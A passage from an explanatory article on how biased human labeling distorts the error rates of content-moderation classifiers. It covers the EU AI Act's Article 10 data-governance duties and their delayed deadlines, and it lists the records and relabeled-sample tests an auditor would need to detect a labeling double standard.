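The accuracy of the measured hit rate and false positive rate depends on which labels are wrong. If reliable borrowers are marked as unreliable at random, those still labeled reliable are a typical sample, so the hit rate is accurate. But the mislabeled borrowers contaminate the negative labels, which distorts the false positive rate. Strict moderators instead add harmless posts to the positive labels, which distorts the hit rate, so a rule requiring equal hit rates would be suspect. Because they flag the harmless posts that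 look worst rather than random ones, the posts left among the negative labels are unusually mild, and the false positive rate can mislead as well.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have suitable practices for preparing training, validation and test data, explicitly including labeling, and to state what the data are supposed to measure. Providers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. An annex to the Act requires the technical documentation to describe labeling procedures where relevant.

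These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026 that delayed them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mainly bought the EU more time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for systems in the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. The deadline for other high-risk systems, mainly AI in regulated products such as medical devices, is August 2028. The data governance duties for the eight areas did not change.

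Software that detects cancer would often fall into the high-risk categories, but a classifier that only removes bullying posts from a social network generally would not. Article 10 doesn't mention labelers' thresholds or set a maximum acceptable difference between groups. A provider could describe its labeling process in detail and still not know whether its labelers applied a double standard.

### What an auditor should ask for

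The following records would let an auditor check:

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Gold-item results for each group | Whether d' and the implied threshold differ between groups, and whether there are enough items to tell |
| Each labeler's threshold and assignments | Whether a few people or the whole pool are off target, and whose posts the strictest labelers handled |
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates | Whether labels shifted when the wording changed |
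| Pay, bonus and rejection rules, with dates | Whether one answer was safer or better paid |
| Test results on independently relabeled posts | Whether the classifier's error rates differ between groups |

The auditor should also ask for every individual label, because nobody can estimate the labelers' errors from majority votes alone.

An auditor who can get only one of these should choose the test on relabeled posts, since it can reveal a bias that all the original annotators share. The posts should be a random sample of what the classifier handles in use, and the new panel shouldn't see the classifier's answers. With 1,000 harmless posts from each group, the difference between false positive rates of 10% and 5% has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. If 20% of posts are violations, the same sample contains about 250 violating posts per group, and the difference between miss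 rates of 20% and 30% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.
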